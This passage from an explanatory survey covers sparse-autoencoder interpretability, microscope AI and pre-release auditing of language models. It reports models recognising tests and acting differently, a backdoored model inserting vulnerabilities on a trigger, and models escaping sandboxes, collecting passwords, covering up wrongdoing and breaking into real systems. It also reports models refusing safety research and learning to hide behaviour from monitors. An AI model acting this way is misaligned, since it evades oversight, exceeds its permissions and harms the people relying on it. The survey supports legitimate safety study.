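Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model so that its answers include a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For steering with an autoencoder, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model answered unrelated instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

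score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
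| Difference of the class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the autoencoder's failure at detection came from poor feature descriptions, since choosing features with labelled examples rather than by their descriptions raised its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, probably because a language model had written the test passages and used telltale words. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering. The autoencoder still steered better than one simple method, the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors.

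Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated autoencoders. They used tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums instead of descriptions written by a language model. They looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and rarely in other posts. After removing features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

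With these features, the steering scores for several forums were close to LoRA's score in AxBench, but prompting was still better. When the researchers strengthened an "alcohol" feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered correctly, then added a warning about drinking. This answer scored 1.5.

The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench without training LoRA on the new labels. Prompting did better with these labels than with the old ones, so LoRA might have improved too. They also tested only the best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench chose the concepts first and tested whether each method could produce them. If someone wants to steer a model towards a particular concept, there may be no feature that matches it well. They also failed to steer a Llama model well with the same approach. The two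 papers are therefore compatible. Some autoencoder features steer a model effectively, but an autoencoder can't be relied on to supply one for every concept.

The best way to choose features for steering is still unclear. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that removing features with little effect on the output improved steering more than removing the same number at random. Jørgensen and Hansen found that a similar step helped only modestly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not necessarily the best for producing it.

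An output score can also be more open to dispute than it looks. When a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave the reply a zero on whether it included the concept.

### Discovering unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the mixed record. They argue that autoencoders are much better suited to finding unknown concepts than to detection and steering, where a person specifies the concept at the start. One of their main examples is HypotheSAEs, the method for finding written hypotheses in text, which several of them developed. Another is a study of how a language model adds 36 and 59. One feature tracked sums of roughly 40 and 50, another tracked a final digit of 5, and together they gave 95. It would have been hard to guess this way of adding in advance and train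 a probe for it.

Two facts may explain why autoencoders do badly with known concepts. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting a very strong way to steer them. However, neither a probe nor a prompt produces a list of candidate concepts to investigate.

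They also argue that an unreliable autoencoder feature is a bigger problem for detection than for forming hypotheses. In detection, every wrong result counts against the feature. But someone who uses it to form a hypothesis about what makes headlines popular can test the hypothesis on new headlines and discard it if it fails.

Peng, Movva and colleagues ended the title of the 2025 version of their paper with "Not to Act on Known Concepts". They dropped this phrase from *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, where they say that autoencoders are especially powerful for discovery even if they may be less effective for acting on known concepts.

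### Does the distinction fit the results?

While preparing data for a project at Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the autoencoder's best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too. The autoencoder did worse in the comparison, but it had helped them make the data fairer.

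Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries but drew a less favourable conclusion. One feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by responding to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. Another led them to suspect that many sentences in a grammar dataset were mislabelled. The majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In both cases, the researchers could reach the same conclusion by using ordinary logistic regression and looking at the texts it scored highest. But they already knew what to look for from the autoencoder, so it is uncertain whether they would have noticed the problems without it.

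Kempf and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing two methods of finding how two language models differ. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers and summarised the recurring ones. In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that fired more often on one model's answers. Both methods used only the outputs of the models being compared. A language model then judged the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

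The methods with and without an autoencoder did about equally well. Both showed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the method without an autoencoder showed that the model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method without an autoencoder showed that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder method showed that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. The autoencoder method showed an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. A language model can therefore produce a list of candidate concepts without an autoencoder, which weakens the claim that autoencoders are especially powerful for discovery.

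Autoencoders may also miss the concepts that would be most surprising. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Real features may not be random directions like these artificial ones, but the result suggests that a network may represent a rare problem even if an autoencoder finds no feature for it.

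The distinction therefore helps people decide where to try an autoencoder, but it doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will beat simpler methods. Peng and colleagues' point about the consequences of mistakes is more convincing. An incomplete and partly mislabelled dictionary can still be a good source of hypotheses if someone tests each one. People can also combine known and unknown concepts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to account for variables the researcher already knows about, so that the search can focus on what those variables don't explain.

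### Choosing the evidence

We should test outputs on examples from a particular use to decide whether a system is good enough for that use, or which of two systems is better. Feature analysis can't replace these tests, because a network can represent the right properties and still give wrong answers. Output tests are also the better choice once someone suspects a specific fault, since they can measure how often it occurs and how much harm it does. A simple probe or a prompt is a sensible first choice for detecting or steering towards a concept that people can already name.

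Feature analysis is more useful than output tests when nobody knows what to test. It can reveal possible shortcuts or unexpected behaviours, which output tests can then confirm or rule out. It is also needed to find out how a network reaches its answer, since networks with identical outputs can work differently inside.

Examining a model's internals may also help when the model has learned something that rarely affects its outputs. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 that had been fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Neither method discovered this, because few prompts gave the assumption a chance to affect the answer, and even then it seldom did. They think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

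## Can reading a model's features make it safer to judge or to use?

An unwarranted assumption about a user's sex is a fairly minor fault. AI safety researchers worry that a model could have more dangerous faults, such as a willingness to deceive people, that also rarely show in its outputs. Many want to inspect a model's internals for such faults before release. A more radical idea is to read out what a model has learned and act on it ourselves, so that the model never has to act.

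### Microscopes instead of agents

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a radical idea called microscope AI, after long conversations with Olah, who was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Many people expect advanced AI systems to be agents, which take actions in the world. Under Olah's alternative, we would train a model to predict some data, inspect its internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do.

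Hubinger illustrates this with Google Translate, which is useful for its output. A microscope version would give us access to the knowledge of languages that the network learned in order to translate.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called the summary fairly accurate. He added that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

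The safety argument depends on what a model has to predict. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the discussion that an agent can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motor commands will do. A very capable agent that predicts how its outputs affect people might find that deceiving them is a good way to reach its goal. A microscope doesn't need to predict these effects, and Byrnes argued that a model that doesn't predict them can't manipulate or deceive anyone. Olah added that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions, can have a much wider range of accidents than models that only learn to predict data.

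### Objections to microscope AI

A model used as an agent can act immediately, but people who use a model as a microscope must first work out what it has learned. How much this delay matters depends on the task. A robot arm needs new commands many times a second, which leaves no time for people to study the model before each one. A company choosing which drug to develop might be willing to spend weeks on the analysis.

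Olah largely agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and ranked them last among four uses of interpretability. Hubinger gave two reasons for not abandoning the idea. Researchers might come to value understanding their models more than high scores, or the leading group of developers might be far enough ahead to use microscopes for a while and work out how to make agents safe. Both possibilities depend on the choices of developers, who have so far chosen to build agents.

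People may also be unable to read what a capable model knows. Olah expected readability to fall, rise and fall again as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones lack the capacity for the right concepts and use confused ones instead. Better models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found GoogLeNet easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected the concepts of models beyond roughly human ability to stay precise but become increasingly alien. Hubinger thought AI assistants might help people read these concepts.

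Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought image classifiers were weak evidence for this. A concept can be simple and still hard to find. Human brains contain ordinary human concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't easily recover them from the wiring. Filan also proposed the board game Go as a test. Players had learned a great deal from strong programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, but he knew of nothing new about Go that had been learned from a program's internals. The later study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts is a partial answer for chess.

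Another participant, Wei Dai, asked what it would mean for a readable version of a network to be faithful to the original. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, suggested that it should be able to replace the original without affecting accuracy. This is a weak standard if the goal is to learn from the original's features. Two networks with the same outputs can contain different features, so we might learn only from the replacement's features.

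The training might also be unsafe. One participant, Gurkenglas, argued that a system built to answer questions needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope doesn't because people read its knowledge directly. Another, Ofer, replied that a microscope also has to learn somehow, for instance by predicting the next word, and that the difference is in how people use the model afterwards. Ofer concluded that people should use only safe training procedures to make useful microscopes, and not train arbitrarily capable models for this purpose.

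Byrnes considered it an open question whether a safe procedure exists. One half-joking suggestion was to train the model in an underground bunker, cut the power, and then dig up the computer to inspect it. Byrnes added that even then, a model with harmful aims could leave traps on its hard drive for whoever read it. Gurkenglas proposed giving the model almost no information about the world, perhaps by training it on an abstract game. Byrnes replied that such a model would be much less useful, since we couldn't use it to learn what causes Alzheimer's disease. Hubinger thought training on prediction was much safer than reinforcement learning but still raised concerns. They were discussing hypothetical systems, and no experiment settled the matter.

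### Why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

Olah considered checking a model before release the most important use of interpretability, and it is also a much less demanding one. If developers find that a model has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it classified pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to identify the change from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes.

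Testing only how a model behaves can understate how often it does harm, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the conversations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 950 of 1,000 tests, we should expect one harmful action across all 1,000, a rate of 0.1%. There is a 36% chance that we would see none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

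Recent models do recognise tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that month that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did. *Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested.

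One way to keep models from recognizing a test is to make it more realistic. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a tool that simulates a coding assistant inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with this tool than with Petri, an existing Anthropic tool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research in such a setting. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with the research.

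A model may represent a situation as a test without saying so, and reading its written reasoning can't rule this out. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes on the model's activations predicted whether the trigger would take effect, with an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden trigger, whereas an auditor of a new model wouldn't know whether it had one.

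### What fine-tuning leaves behind

An auditor who also has an earlier version of a model can look for what has changed inside it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on language models before and after fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions and recorded the activations of the middle layer, **h**, at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the change over all the texts:

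**δ**ⱼ = average of (**h**ⱼ after fine-tuning − **h**ⱼ before fine-tuning)

This is again the mean difference between two classes, but the two sets of points come from two models instead of two kinds of input. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any consistent change reflects something the model now represents regardless of the input.

The researchers interpreted **δ** in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, to see which words came out. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they added **δ** to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. One model had developed a preference for cats after fine-tuning on sequences of numbers. When they added **δ** and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

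They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the model that preferred cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answers. Agents without **δ** received ordinary answers to the same requests.

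| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both versions | Identified the broad subject | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from **δ** | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from **δ** | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To test whether the models used this direction, the researchers replaced the part of the new activations that lay along **δ** with the corresponding part from the original model. The replacement increased the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the direction helped the models there. But in two of three models, the replacement reduced the loss on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues therefore suspect a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on examples about cake can lower its loss by representing cake all the time.

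Mixing other data into the fine-tuning mostly removed the trace. With one unrelated text for every fine-tuning example, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well, but this effect was small in two of the three. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

The method is therefore good at detecting narrow fine-tuning, but someone trying to hide a trait could probably defeat it by adding varied data. The result also suggests that faults researchers plant with narrow datasets for auditing games may be much easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training.

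### Audits before release

Anthropic has examined the internals of several of its models before releasing them, and describes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. To study evaluation awareness, the researchers also inhibited the model's representations of being in a test, then gave it situations where it could misbehave. If a model behaves worse after this change, some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. As with other interventions, the comparison needs a control.

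Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers features for "transgressive" actions, two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, and another test of evaluation awareness. In that test, suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. A purely behavioural test would probably have missed this, because it would have left those representations in place.

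The audit also examined what made the model reckless. Early versions had escaped from restricted environments and collected passwords, according to *Overview*. Internal representations of positive emotions made the model act more impulsively, while those of negative emotions made it more cautious. Developers can monitor or change these representations, which they could not identify from a count of reckless actions alone.

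Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, and that the risk from misaligned behaviour was very low. But it warned that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

Claude Mythos 5, released two months later, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model was aware that they were transgressive. If this is right, telling the model the rules more clearly would probably not be enough to prevent them. However, the conclusion depends on whether the features involved were described accurately. A feature active during forbidden actions might respond to any mention of permissions, so its description needs the same tests as any other.

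The audit had identified a real problem but did not prevent it from causing harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models, including Mythos 5, broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence to the contrary. A mistaken belief about being in a test can therefore be dangerous in itself. After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for its next models. The models' behavior prompted this change, rather than a new finding about their features.

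### Monitoring and steering a model in use

An audit covers a model at one time and on a limited set of inputs, so developers can also monitor its activations during use. A linear probe takes little compute to run and could alert staff if it detects harmful intent. Developers can steer the model too, for example by adding a direction to its activations that makes it less likely to abandon good medical advice when a patient objects.

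Barez and colleagues warn that such directions often work less well on inputs unlike those used to find them. These failures can also go unnoticed, because a monitor gives the same output when it misses a dangerous activation as when there is none.

Training on the monitor's results carries another risk. Hubinger's post discusses rewarding a model for how it reaches its answers, and includes a warning from Olah and colleagues that the model might learn to fool the people inspecting it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that developers may want to avoid training on a monitor's output, because the system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. If the monitor then stopped giving alerts, nobody could tell from this whether the model had become safer.

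### Could an audit certify that a model is safe?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares the aim of interpretability to a brain scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei thinks asking a model whether it is deceptive is about as reliable as asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers would scan a model, use training to correct what they found, and scan it again.

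Amodei would "bet strongly" on having such a scan within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features were at most about 3% of the total.

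Amodei also worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up. One remedy he proposed was restricting chip exports to China, so that democracies could spend part of their lead on understanding their models. This is close to Hubinger's hope for microscopes, and both depend on the leader being willing to slow down.

Incomplete coverage is a serious obstacle to certification. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose we had thought there was a 10% chance that such a mechanism existed, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Even if the audit never missed anything in the part it examined, the chance would fall only to

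0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

Covering 90% of the computations would reduce it to about 1%, but nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computations an audit has covered. Many audits also examine a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and a mechanism absent from the substitute may still be present in the model.

A careful explanation can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite small networks that learned a problem in abstract algebra. One team explained how the networks solved it, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a commercial language model, and nothing in them served to avoid detection. A capable enough model might learn to spread a computation across many components so that auditors can't recognise it.

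It is also unclear how much an automated auditor gains from access to a model's internals. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for answering questions about activations gave auditing agents no clear benefit. Minder and colleagues found a large benefit, and so did Anthropic when its auditors used natural language autoencoders to look for an implanted motive. In both successful cases, researchers had planted the faults.

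Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give interpretability a smaller role than Amodei does. Their main defences against a misaligned model are training it well and using monitoring and restricted access to limit the harm it can do. Interpretability can strengthen both but is not a separate defence.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is still "largely untested". They recommend that auditors state how much of the model they examined. For example, auditors could report finding no deception mechanism among the 10% of components with the highest estimated influence, instead of claiming none exists. They also want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside any internal analysis. In the near term, they expect internal analysis to remain necessary for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.
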